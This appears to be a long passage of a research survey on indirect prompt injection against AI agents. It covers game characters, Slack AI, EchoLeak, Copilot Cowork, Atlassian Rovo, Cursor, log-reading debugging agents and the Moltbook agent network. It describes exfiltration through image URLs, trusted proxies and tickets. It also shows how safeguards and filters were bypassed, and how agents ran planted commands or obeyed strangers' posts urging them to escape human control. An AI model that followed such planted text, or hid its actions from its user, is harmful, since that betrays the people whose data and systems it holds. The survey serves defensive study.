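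The models that Li and Chen tested are well behind those of late 2026 and only described what they saw. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests whether an agent in AI2-THOR, a simulated home, carries out planted actions. But it supplies the notices and labels in the scene as text, which makes the attacker's job easier than if the agent had to read them from a camera image. *CHAI* (2025) used optimised signs to mislead systems for landing a drone, driving a car and tracking a target, with success rates of up to 93%.

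Some signs are there to help the agent, so it shouldn't ignore all writing. In a demonstration in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user told a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note saying that the paint was still wet. An agent running on GPT-4o ignored the note and moved the toy. In a second demonstration, words in a nearby artwork led the agent to raise a false alarm and refuse a legitimate request. *CHAI* concludes that an agent has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. A Minecraft agent has the same problem with a sign that warns of lava, because the player who put it up may be trying to help or to keep others away from a diamond mine.

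### Game characters and shared game masters

Some games use language models for their non-player characters, which no human controls. In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave a model the role of John, a nobleman in a medieval town who must hide his past ties to a secret society. They sent it 30 messages from a player's character, including direct questions, promises of discretion and orders to ignore its instructions, and judged the replies by hand.

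The researchers counted three of the 30 messages as getting John to reveal the secret, which may be an overcount. In one of the three replies, John expressed surprise that the player had belonged to the society, and in another he only mentioned rumours about it. The model was small, with 3.8 billion parameters, and each message started a new conversation, so the player could not build up pressure on John over several messages.

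Manipulating a game character through conversation differs from writing text on a sign or in an item name, because the player addresses the character directly. The character serves the game's developer, and no other player's agent reads the message later. A player who succeeds mostly spoils their own game, though Shiomi and colleagues point out that the character's prompt could also contain development details that the studio wants to keep private.

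In tabletop role-playing games, a game master tells the story and applies the rules. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to a language model in a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons. Each player types what their character does, and the model continues the story for the whole group. A player who persuades the model to break the rules can therefore ruin the game for the others.

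To prevent this, a second model acts as a judge. It reads each action and the game state, then either passes the action to the game master or rejects it with an explanation. Berlaimont and colleagues used 11 kinds of persuasion to try to get the judge to approve forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from too far away. These included begging, flattery, lies about the rules, and fake data fields marking the action as valid, which is a simple form of the data injection that Choi and colleagues studied. They ran ten prompts of each kind 20 times on each of four models. The judge usually rejected the actions, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, approved them much more often than Gemma 2, with 9 billion.

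Six of the nine experienced players who tried the game said the checks were easy or fairly easy to bypass. The judge also rejected honest actions. It stopped a female character from exploring alone but let a male character do so, and it wouldn't let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts have no bodies.

A bad decision by the judge can have lasting effects. CriticaLLM stores text about past events on individual squares of the map and loads it into the game master's prompt when a player comes near. If the judge accepts a false claim about a door or a chest, the result may still be there when another player arrives. The persuasion tests covered only the judge's immediate decision, so they don't show how often that would happen.

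### Incidents in live games and the limits on harm

There appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a stranger's text in a live game took control of a language-model agent and harmed its owner. The evidence for games is mostly developers' warnings and laboratory work.

In the closest case, players of Old School RuneScape found that a short question in the chat made many bots answer with strings of numbers, according to GamesRadar's *After report on MMO's bot problem, players bait piles of clankers*. The bots seemed to share one script, and nothing indicates that they used a language model, so this was not prompt injection. SpaceMolt's developers describe a prompt injection in their game, but an owner used it on his own agent. After the agent blew up a new cargo ship with the self-destruct command, he forbade the command and used the injection to keep the agent from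 finding out which command he had forbidden.

Some attacks may have gone unnoticed. In February 2026, SpaceMolt added a page where owners can read their agents' in-game chats, which makes it easier to check for suspected attacks (SpaceMolt, 2026).

An agent that can act only inside a game can lose only what the game's rules allow. In SpaceMolt, a player whose ship is destroyed loses the ship and its cargo but keeps all credits and skills. The limit of one action every ten seconds gives an owner some time to step in. Direct trades complete on both sides at once, so nobody can take an agent's goods and then refuse to pay, although the server doesn't check whether the agreed price is sensible. The operator can also compensate players for losses. *SpaceMolt*, an account of building the game by its creator, Langworth, mentions a private command for giving players credits. Losses matter more in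 games where players sell gold or items for real money.

These limits protect the owner only if the agent has no other access. Langworth invites people to play with whatever AI tool they already use, including Claude Code, ChatGPT and OpenClaw, and remarks in the same post that OpenClaw completes the lethal trifecta. Such an agent may read a stranger's forum post in SpaceMolt while it has access to its owner's email. The game's server can restrict what the agent does to its ship, but not what it does with the email.

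## Shared documents, chat channels and tickets at work

A workplace assistant needs access to its owner's email, files and chats because it is used to find things in them. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites. It then adds the most relevant passages to the model's context, and the model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The employee doesn't choose the passages and may never have opened the documents they come from.

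These assistants normally search only what their owner is allowed to read, which stops a junior employee from using one to see the board's minutes. But owners can read much that other people wrote, including shared documents, posts in public channels, customers' support tickets and all incoming email. Permission to read a text doesn't mean that anyone should do what its author asks. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, points out that although only employees can use Microsoft 365 Copilot, its searches expose it to threats from outside the organisation.

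### A Slack channel with one member

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In 2024 it searched the user's private channels and all public channels, including those the user had never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published that August by the security firm PromptArmor, describes an attack that therefore required only an ordinary account in the workspace. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts a message there.

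The victim had saved an API key, a kind of password for programs, in a private channel and later asked Slack AI for it. The search returned both the private note and the attacker's message, and the model followed the instructions in the message. The victim saw an error notice in place of the key, with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server. The attacker never had access to the private channel and didn't need to know what was in it.

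Slack AI was supposed to cite every message behind an answer, but it cited only the victim's own note. The attacker's message was not on the first page of search results either. In a second test, PromptArmor got Slack AI to add a phishing link to a summary of a manager's messages, and this time the citation led to the attacker's channel.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because all members of a workspace can view messages in public channels and this was "intended behavior". This did not address PromptArmor's complaint, which was that the model followed instructions in such messages. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) deployed a patch the same day. Slack described the circumstances as very limited and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

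### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs published in June 2025, required neither the account nor the click from the victim that the Slack attack needed. Anyone who could email an employee could plant the text, and the employee didn't have to open the email. Copilot retrieved it when the employee asked about a related subject, and the researchers had written it to match many common office topics. The attack could then send out anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and files retrieved with the employee's access.

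The data left in the address of an image. To display an image, a browser requests it from the server named in the image's address. The address can also contain other text, which the server's owner can read in the logs. If the model includes such an image in its answer, the browser sends the request without the user clicking anything.

Microsoft had four safeguards against this kind of attack, and Aim Labs got past all of them. A classifier meant to detect planted instructions missed the email because its text was worded like advice to an employee. A filter that removed outside links did not catch every way of writing one. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. Copilot's citations could have exposed the email, but the attack suppressed them.

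Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses a more privileged one, a situation known as the confused deputy problem. He thinks an email from outside the organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it. None of the four safeguards enforced this rule.

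### A document shared without notice

Google Docs lets anyone share a document with another user without notifying them, and the recipient's search tools can find the document immediately. The security company Lakera used this feature to attack a developer's computer through Cursor, a coding agent that the developer had connected to Google Docs.

The attacker shared documents whose titles could belong to any project. When the developer asked Cursor to fetch the latest technical requirements, the agent found one of these documents and followed its instructions to download and run a script. The script collected the developer's keys for cloud services and code repositories, and the credentials for the Google Docs connection. It also left the attacker a way back into the machine.

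By default, Cursor asks before it runs a command. The developer in the demonstration had exempted Python to avoid constant requests, so any Python script could run without approval. Without that exemption, the developer would have seen a request for approval. The request may not have been enough, since the coding agents that Choi and colleagues deceived gave their users a false explanation of what they were approving.

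Lakera reports no response from Google or Cursor's developers and argues that there is no bug to patch, because every component worked as intended. It recommends keeping Python off the exemption list, screening what connected tools return (Lakera sells a product for this), and accepting shared documents only from trusted domains. The last measure would have kept this document out of Cursor's search results, but it would not stop an attack by a colleague or by someone using a colleague's stolen account. Lakera describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

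### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

In May 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks in Microsoft 365 (*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). The victim uploaded a skill that someone else had put online, and five of its 81 lines were malicious. PromptArmor says the attack doesn't depend on how the text reaches the agent, but it demonstrated the attack only with a skill. The attack might work less well through a shared document, because an agent loads a skill in order to follow it.

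The victim asked for a review of the week's work. The agent used the victim's access to collect download links that worked for anyone who had them. It put the links in image addresses and sent the images to the victim in a Teams message. When the victim opened the message, Teams requested the images, and the links reached the attacker.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. In practice, it sent messages to its own user without asking, and users could not change this. Displaying such a message alone could contact an outside server, even though no one else received the message. The victim could review the agent's completed steps without seeing the message's contents.

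The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the strongest models available, instead of letting Cowork choose between that model and a smaller one. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for recent documents, so the attacker got more files.

PromptArmor describes the attack as a risk of the product's design and reports no fix from Microsoft. Administrators can block downloads from SharePoint, but employees then can't open the affected files in Word or Excel.

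### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, where teams track tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both and other services that a company connects. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by PromptArmor on 5 August 2026, describes an attack in which the victim uploaded a file that they had found online and an outsider had written. PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source of text from outsiders.

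The victim asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo used the victim's access to collect tickets and Confluence pages, put their contents into a web address on the attacker's server, and opened that address. Someone who returned to the chat later saw only suggestions about the tickets.

The organisation in the demonstration had turned off web search, but Rovo could still open web addresses, and nothing checked whether it had composed an address itself. Nobody has to approve the step that sends the data out. PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News (2026) disputes the label because the victim has to upload the file and make a request.

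PromptArmor had reported the flaw on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number two days later but did not reply to later messages, and the attack still worked when PromptArmor published. The Hacker News found no confirmation of a fix as of 8 August. A post on Atlassian Community, which is not an official statement, says that Rovo treats malicious text in a file as data and not as commands, but PromptArmor's demonstration contradicts this.

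Another security firm, Varonis, had found a different way into Rovo. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's request already filled in, so that one click ran it. The request came from the link, not from shared text. In the demonstration, Rovo sent out a private API key from Confluence. Atlassian fixed the link flaw on 8 July and paid a $6,000 bounty, but neither firm reported whether the fix also affected attacks through files.

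### Changed figures in a Word document

An attacker can also do harm without stealing data. Håkon Måløy's blog post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) describes an employee who uses Copilot in Word to draft a financial report and adds an outside market analysis as source material. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change the company's own figures in the report. Copilot also copies the instructions into the new document, where they can affect the next report that draws on it.

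Måløy told Microsoft about the attack on 6 March 2026. In early April, Microsoft introduced a new editing mode that stopped the original version. On the day Måløy confirmed this, he succeeded with a version that used a different task. On 14 July, Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and the next day he reproduced the attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, while the attack still worked, but left out the attack's wording. He advises people to check outside documents before giving them to Copilot and to review what it produces.

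| Case | Who could write | Agent and access used | What happened | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Any member of the workspace | Slack AI, with the user's private channels | A key left through a link the user clicked | Patched on the day of publication |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who could email the user | Microsoft 365 Copilot, with the user's mail, files and chats | Data left through an image that loaded automatically | Patched before publication |
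| Google document, undated | Anyone who could share a document with the user | Cursor, with the developer's computer | A script took the developer's keys | None reported |
| Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | The author of a skill the user uploaded | Copilot Cowork, with the user's files | Download links left through images in a message to the user | None reported |
| Rovo, August 2026 | The author of a file the user uploaded | Rovo, with the user's tickets and documents | Data left in a web address that Rovo opened | No confirmed fix as of 8 August |
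| Copilot in Word, July 2026 | The author of a document used as source material | Copilot, with the report being drafted | Copilot changed figures in the report | Two attempts, neither sufficient |

### Many ways out and one cause

In most of these cases, the data left as part of a web address, which was opened by the user, a browser, Teams or the agent itself. Chat platforms can also open the address, because they fetch posted links to show a preview. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) explains that an agent that posts such a link can leak data before anyone clicks it. Programs that post to Slack can turn off these previews for their own messages.

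Attackers can sometimes extract data without using a web address. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes a June 2025 demonstration by Cato, another security company, against Atlassian's connector for outside AI tools. A member of the public filed a support ticket, and an employee used an agent to process it. The agent followed the instructions in the ticket and wrote internal data into the same ticket, where that person could read it. A ban on outside web requests would not have prevented this, because replying to tickets is part of the agent's job.

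Vendors have mostly responded by closing whichever route the researchers reported. Since EchoLeak, researchers have found several more in Microsoft's assistants:

- One attack used the preview of web content in Copilot, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.
- SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, sent data through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that it started with a link, like RovoBlast.
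- On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, described three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They came from Cato AI Labs, as Aim Labs is now called.

The ReLeak attacks again started with an email that the victim didn't have to open. The data left through an image's address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The code could send data out even though Microsoft's documentation described the environment it ran in as cut off from the internet. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and had also patched the other two attacks.

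A list of approved addresses can fail to stop data theft because a company will naturally include its own services, some of which fetch outside addresses for legitimate reasons. EchoLeak passed data through Teams this way, and SearchLeak used Bing. Varonis concludes that whenever a vendor blocks one trusted route, attackers will look for the next. Willison (2026), commenting on the Cowork attack, called this kind of data theft the biggest challenge in designing agents.

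Each of these fixes makes the next attack harder to build, but none removed the cause. The assistant still reads an outsider's text together with its owner's private data and lets that text determine what happens to the data. The fixes for Word targeted the model's behaviour rather than a route by which data could leave, and they also failed. Limiting who can share documents removes some hostile text before it reaches the model. Ravia's rule about outside emails would address the cause directly, and information-flow control is an attempt to enforce such rules.

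### Error logs that any user can write to

The files and messages in these cases had identifiable authors. An error log is produced by an application, but it can also contain text written by users. When a user's input causes an error, the application usually copies the input into the log to help with diagnosis. Anyone who can use a company's website can therefore put text in its logs, where a debugging agent with access to the company's cloud systems may read it.

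To measure the risk, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted 32 commands in realistic cloud logs, error reports and similar records. Another ten records contained ordinary errors and no attack. Eight models investigated each record five times under each of three sets of instructions. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. In the main test, the instructions allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems.

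| Model | Tried to run the planted command exactly | Tried to run any dangerous command | Tried to run a dangerous command when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
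| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Planted text can lead a model to try a dangerous command even when the model doesn't run the planted one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, and it recognised an attack in 71.9% of attempts, but in 19.4% it tried to run a dangerous command of its own. It never did this on the harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, which suggests that some of its apparent failures came from a general readiness to make changes. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed it, and tried to run the rest.

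The most successful attacks looked like routine repair advice. In five attempts at each, GPT-4o always refused a command marked as a system override and always accepted one that cited a made-up company procedure. Devstral's stated reason for running a planted command was that the logs documented the solution. Debugging agents are especially vulnerable to such attacks because they read logs to find out what to do next.

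When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, seven of the eight ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of attempts, but Llama 3.3 still did so in 30%. With this instruction, the owner has to make the repairs. Shah prefers limits outside the model, such as not giving tools for making changes to an agent that only investigates, or requiring a person to approve changes.

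Filters offered little protection. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor detected none, although both detected the same text when the surrounding log format was removed. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool outputs. Google told Shah that such bypasses were outside the scope of its reward programme.

Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and newer models may do better. He wrote the attacks by hand and identified dangerous commands with simple text patterns, which can misclassify some. His agents could run any command, but many companies restrict theirs, so he regards the results as an upper limit on the harm.

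### Demonstrations and known victims

Security researchers staged all the workplace attacks in the first table, and none has a known victim. Microsoft said that attackers had not taken customer data through EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Cato AI Labs knows of no real use of the ReLeak attacks. Neither report on Rovo mentions a real attack, though The Hacker News cautions that this doesn't prove there were none.

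Victims might easily miss such an attack. Slack AI left the attacker's message out of its citations, Rovo's chat showed only ordinary suggestions, and Cowork hid the message it had sent. A statement from Microsoft is better evidence than a lack of customer complaints, because a vendor can check its own server records.

Criminals have started to try these techniques. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails that tried to deceive the human reader and also contained hidden instructions for AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The emails don't show that any assistant obeyed the instructions.

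The attack on the coding assistant Cline reached real users. The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports had permission to run commands and edit files, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the altered release came out on 17 February 2026, eight days after Khan published the flaw, and installed an extra program, OpenClaw.

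Cline's developers withdrew the release after about eight hours, revoked the stolen publishing credential and issued a clean version, according to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026). *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads by then. Fewer people may have been affected than the title implies, because automated systems also download such packages and one person may download them more than once. Most of those affected had probably never seen the issue or used the agent that read it.

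## Social networks where agents read each other's posts

On a social network for agents, an owner signs an agent up once, and the agent then reads strangers' posts on a timer, whereas an assistant at work usually reads a stranger's text because its owner has asked it something. The main example is Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026. Like Reddit, it has topic forums, called submolts, where accounts post, comment and vote. Its rules let people watch but allow only agents to post.

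### What an agent does on Moltbook

Many of Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, which can manage files on its owner's computer (Fortune, 2026). Within days of the launch, Willison warned that such agents combined all three parts of the lethal trifecta (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*).

To join, an agent loads instruction files from Moltbook's website. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes three files. One explains how to post and vote through the site's programming interface, one sets up regular check-ins, and one covers private messages. The first versions set check-ins for every four hours. By the time of *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a study of the site by the security company Zenity Labs, the default was every 30 minutes.

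At each check-in, the agent downloads the current instructions from Moltbook and follows them. The instructions suggest fetching the 15 newest posts from the forums and accounts the agent follows, the 15 newest from the whole site, and the top ten from a list called "Hot". The agent can then comment, vote or post. Goldberg points out in *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook* that whoever controls the address of the instruction files controls the agents. An agent that ignored every order in strangers' posts would still follow an altered instruction file, because its owner told it to follow that file.

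The owner must approve private conversations but not public replies. The files instruct the agent to tell its owner about controversial matters and handle routine ones alone, and the agent decides which are routine.

The "Hot" list changed slowly. Zenity Labs found posts that had stayed near the top for more than 17 days, with 43,000 to 113,000 comments each, because agents returned to the same posts at every check-in. An attacker whose post reached that list could expect the same agents to read it repeatedly.

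### Agents, scripts and people

Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents within days, but they belonged to only about 17,000 people, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz. Moltbook did not check whether an account's posts came from a model or a script. In early February it added a test to keep people out, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that people can solve it by hand or have a language model do it. An owner can also dictate a post to an agent.

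*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people were directing much of it. It also found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered names, in 13.7% of accounts.

A malicious post affects an agent that reads it the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers, however, need to know who or what wrote the replies, because a reply that seems to come from a deceived agent may come from a script or from the attacker.

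### Why the counts of attacks differ

The Moltbook Observatory, run by researchers in Oslo, copies posts from the site without taking part. Its first analysis, *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found that 506 of them, or 2.6%, contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them. One account had written 60 of its posts to get agents to vote for them and follow certain accounts.

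Zhang, Mei and colleagues used the Observatory's data for the nine days to 5 February, when 27,269 agents produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Their pattern-matching program flagged 15,915 suspected attacks, about 3% of all posts and comments. It classed 61.5% of these as API injection, 31.9% as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection. In API injection, a post contains commands for Moltbook's programming interface that the attacker hopes readers will run. Social engineering uses persuasion, such as telling agents to free themselves from human control.

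The 3.7% figure understates how common prompt injection was because it leaves out commands planted for reading agents to run. These are prompt injections too, and the Observatory counted them that way. Together, the two categories make up 65.2% of the flagged items. The program could also label posts as prompt injection when they weren't. The paper's example of prompt injection is a post that reported a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it, which is closer to a bug report. A second scan of the same data, using different patterns, found 5,105 "agent manipulation" attempts, almost nine times as many as the program had classed as prompt injection.

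*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) reported a much higher rate, 10.07% of 137,014 posts and comments. Keane also searched for keywords, but his categories include advertising and text that gives an agent a new persona. In his first, smaller collection, persona text made up 65.2% of the flagged items and advertising 16.7%. Agents on Moltbook often play characters, so many of these posts were probably harmless. Keane gives the rate in the first collection as 18.85% and attributes the later drop to one very active account. However, his counts for that collection, 4,209 of 47,735 items, give a rate of 8.8%, which means the rate did not fall.

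In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found "action-inducing" language in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. A post qualified if it contained even one word such as "use" or "should", so this figure is weak evidence of attacks.

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days, and a security specialist reviewed those it marked as malicious. The model classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful (toxic, manipulative or malicious), but only 1.48% as malicious, which includes scams, credential theft and dangerous commands. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by one person, made 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. The two accounts' total for that day equals about a sixth of the number of posts classed as harmful, so the harmful share of a sample depends heavily on how much of that day it includes.

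*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count, covering 2,615,098 posts up to 14 April. Of these, 9,247 (0.35%) matched at least one of 11 patterns for prompt injection. The share was lower than in January mainly because there were many more posts of other kinds, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. The Observatory's two counts work out at about 170 flagged posts a day in the first three days and 120 a day over the whole period. Both rates are rough because the Observatory missed some posts, including over 90% of those on the busiest day.

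| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | Posts with instructions for reading agents | 2.6% of 19,802 posts |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | Seven types of suspected attack | About 3% of 483,065 posts and comments |
| Keane | Injections, including persona text and advertising | 10.07% of 137,014 posts and comments |
| Manik and Wang | Posts with words that prompt action | 18.4% of 39,026 posts |
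| 10a Labs | Malicious posts, reviewed by a specialist | 1.48% of 228,684 posts |
| Gautam and colleagues | Posts that match 11 injection patterns | 0.35% of 2,615,098 posts |

The figure from 10a Labs is the most reliable for clearly malicious posts because a person checked the posts, but it includes scams that contain no instructions for agents. Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that reads around the clock. If flagged posts were spread evenly, an agent that fetched 15 new posts every half hour would meet one about every ten hours at 0.35%, and about every two hours at 1.48%.

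Avoiding certain forums would not help much, because 10a Labs found malicious posts in ordinary discussions of trading, tools and automation. Some contained no instructions. One offered free access to a commercial model through an unknown server, whose operator could have read everything an agent sent to it.

### Votes and replies as signs of success

Zhang, Mei and colleagues concluded that Moltbook rewarded attacks. Flagged posts had an average score of 309.3, six times the 51.3 average for other posts. They classified the four highest-scoring posts as social engineering, including one that encouraged agents to break their safety guidelines.

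Those four posts had 2.77 million votes between them, at least 56% of all votes on flagged posts, so the average is a poor measure of a typical flagged post. Votes were very unevenly distributed across the whole site. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

The vote counts are also doubtful. The top post had 730,718 votes, although at most 10,037 agents were active in any 24 hours. The reported flaw in the voting system, which involved sending many votes at once, may explain some of this. One anti-human manifesto had 65,306 votes in Riegler and Gautam's report but only 190 in the later paper. Some counts may be too low, since Zenity Labs found that an agent's second vote for a post cancels its first.

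Automation probably also contributed to the top posts' high scores. The accounts behind three of the four had written 65,127 comments, nearly a fifth of all comments on the site. The scores are therefore poor evidence that agents found these posts persuasive, and they can't support the paper's conclusion that social engineering was the most effective kind of attack.

Replies are slightly better evidence. Among replies to flagged posts, 4.9% were compliant, 7.5% were defensive (for example, warnings or reports), and 17.0% discussed the post's ideas. Most of the rest were neutral. Zhang, Mei and colleagues see the discussion as a weakness, because the agents treated a threat as an interesting topic. Replies don't reliably show whether an agent obeyed a post, since it can agree without following the instructions or follow them without replying. Some compliant replies may also have come from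 scripts, since 51.2% of all comments on the site were exact copies of standard texts.

### Bait, attempted theft and warnings

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes how some accounts drew agents in before attacking them. One post claimed from the start that it was already popular, and agents voted for it. Others discussed whether agents were becoming conscious. Zenity Labs suggests that such posts work partly because OpenClaw's default personality file tells the agent it is "becoming someone".

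In one case, an account posted that its owner abused it and that it would publish the owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. Agents that looked through the account's other posts found instructions to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. An agent with access to its owner's wallet might have sent money, but Zenity Labs did not verify that any did.

In the comments, another agent analysed the attack in detail, and others warned against processing the post. Agents also pointed out that the post claiming to be popular was a trick to collect votes. More generally, Manik and Wang found that warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts. They interpret this as agents regulating each other without human moderators, but they identified warnings by keywords and could not tell whether a warning had stopped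 any agent from acting.

Such warnings are weak protection. A warning helps only agents that read and believe it, and it comes from a stranger, just as the attack does. An attacker could also post false warnings about honest accounts.

A researcher at Tenable joined Moltbook in February 2026 by posing as an agent. The researcher's first post in the main forum immediately drew three spam replies: a request to run an installation command to join a church, a request to share a cryptocurrency wallet, and a request to run a command to look at a marketplace. When the researcher asked agents for interviews, several revealed their owners' first names or hobbies. The researcher also tried to get agents to run a command, with "minimal success".

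The researcher saw nothing to suggest that attackers were compromising agents in bulk. This is useful but limited evidence against the more alarming accounts of the site. An agent that leaked a file or sent money would have done so from its owner's computer, and signs of this might not have appeared on Moltbook. 10a Labs also measured only what agents were exposed to, not what they did afterwards.

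### Zenity's campaign

Zenity Labs ran its own campaign, with a harmless goal, to test whether agents would act on a post. Its posts linked to a website that recorded each visitor's IP address.

The researchers first tested drafts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. They gave the agents a copy of Moltbook's list of new posts with one post replaced by a draft. The agents mostly ignored simple injected commands, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded better to posts that told a story, ended with an open question or discussed how agents are set up. Ye and colleagues' point about familiar patterns may explain the difference.

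On the live site, the hardest part was getting agents to see the posts. Spam pushed new posts off the list within about ten minutes. Moltbook also limited how often an account could post and suspended accounts that repeated themselves. Zenity Labs used several accounts, varied its posts and voted for them itself. One post received 35 votes, including 14 from Zenity Labs, and 19 comments from other accounts.

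In less than a week, the website received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. These visits are the clearest evidence that text on Moltbook led strangers' agents to act outside it. Some agents also spread the text further by posting their own versions.

The number of agents is less certain, because one agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one. Zenity Labs gives the total as over 1,000 agents in its summary but as hundreds in its conclusion. The visits show that an outside author could bring many agents to a page of the author's choosing, which could have contained further instructions. But opening a link is a normal part of browsing, so the visits don't show that the same agents would have run a program or given away a password.

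### The exposed database

In Moltbook's first days, readers could not rely on the name above a post to identify its author. Schlicht, the site's founder, has said that AI wrote all of its code. Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is safe to expose if the database restricts what its holder can do, but Moltbook had not set up those restrictions.

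Anyone with the key could read and change almost everything in the database. It contained every agent's API key, so an outsider could post as any of them. It also contained about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of these conversations, agents had shared their owners' keys for other services, such as OpenAI's.

Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January. The first fixes protected the agents' keys and private messages, but outsiders could still rewrite public posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz contacted it.

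A widely shared post suggested that agents were planning a communication channel that humans couldn't read. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a person wrote the post and used the flaw to publish it under an agent's name. Schlicht then replaced every agent's keys.

On Moltbook, the record of who wrote a post could itself be false, whereas the attacks that Choi and colleagues studied only imitated such a record. An impostor could therefore have misled even an agent that trusted only a few well-known accounts and read every field correctly. All the posts in Riegler and Gautam's report date from before the final fix for the exposure, so some may not be by the accounts named on them.

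### Moltbook since its sale to Meta

Activity on Moltbook peaked in the second week, and many accounts tried the site briefly and never returned, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026). The busiest day was 9 February, with 371,085 posts. In March and April, the Observatory recorded a median of 20,421 posts a day.

On 10 March 2026, Meta announced that it had agreed to buy Moltbook and that the site's team would join its Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder reported that existing users could keep using the site temporarily, and quoted Meta's Vishal Shah as saying that Moltbook had established a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

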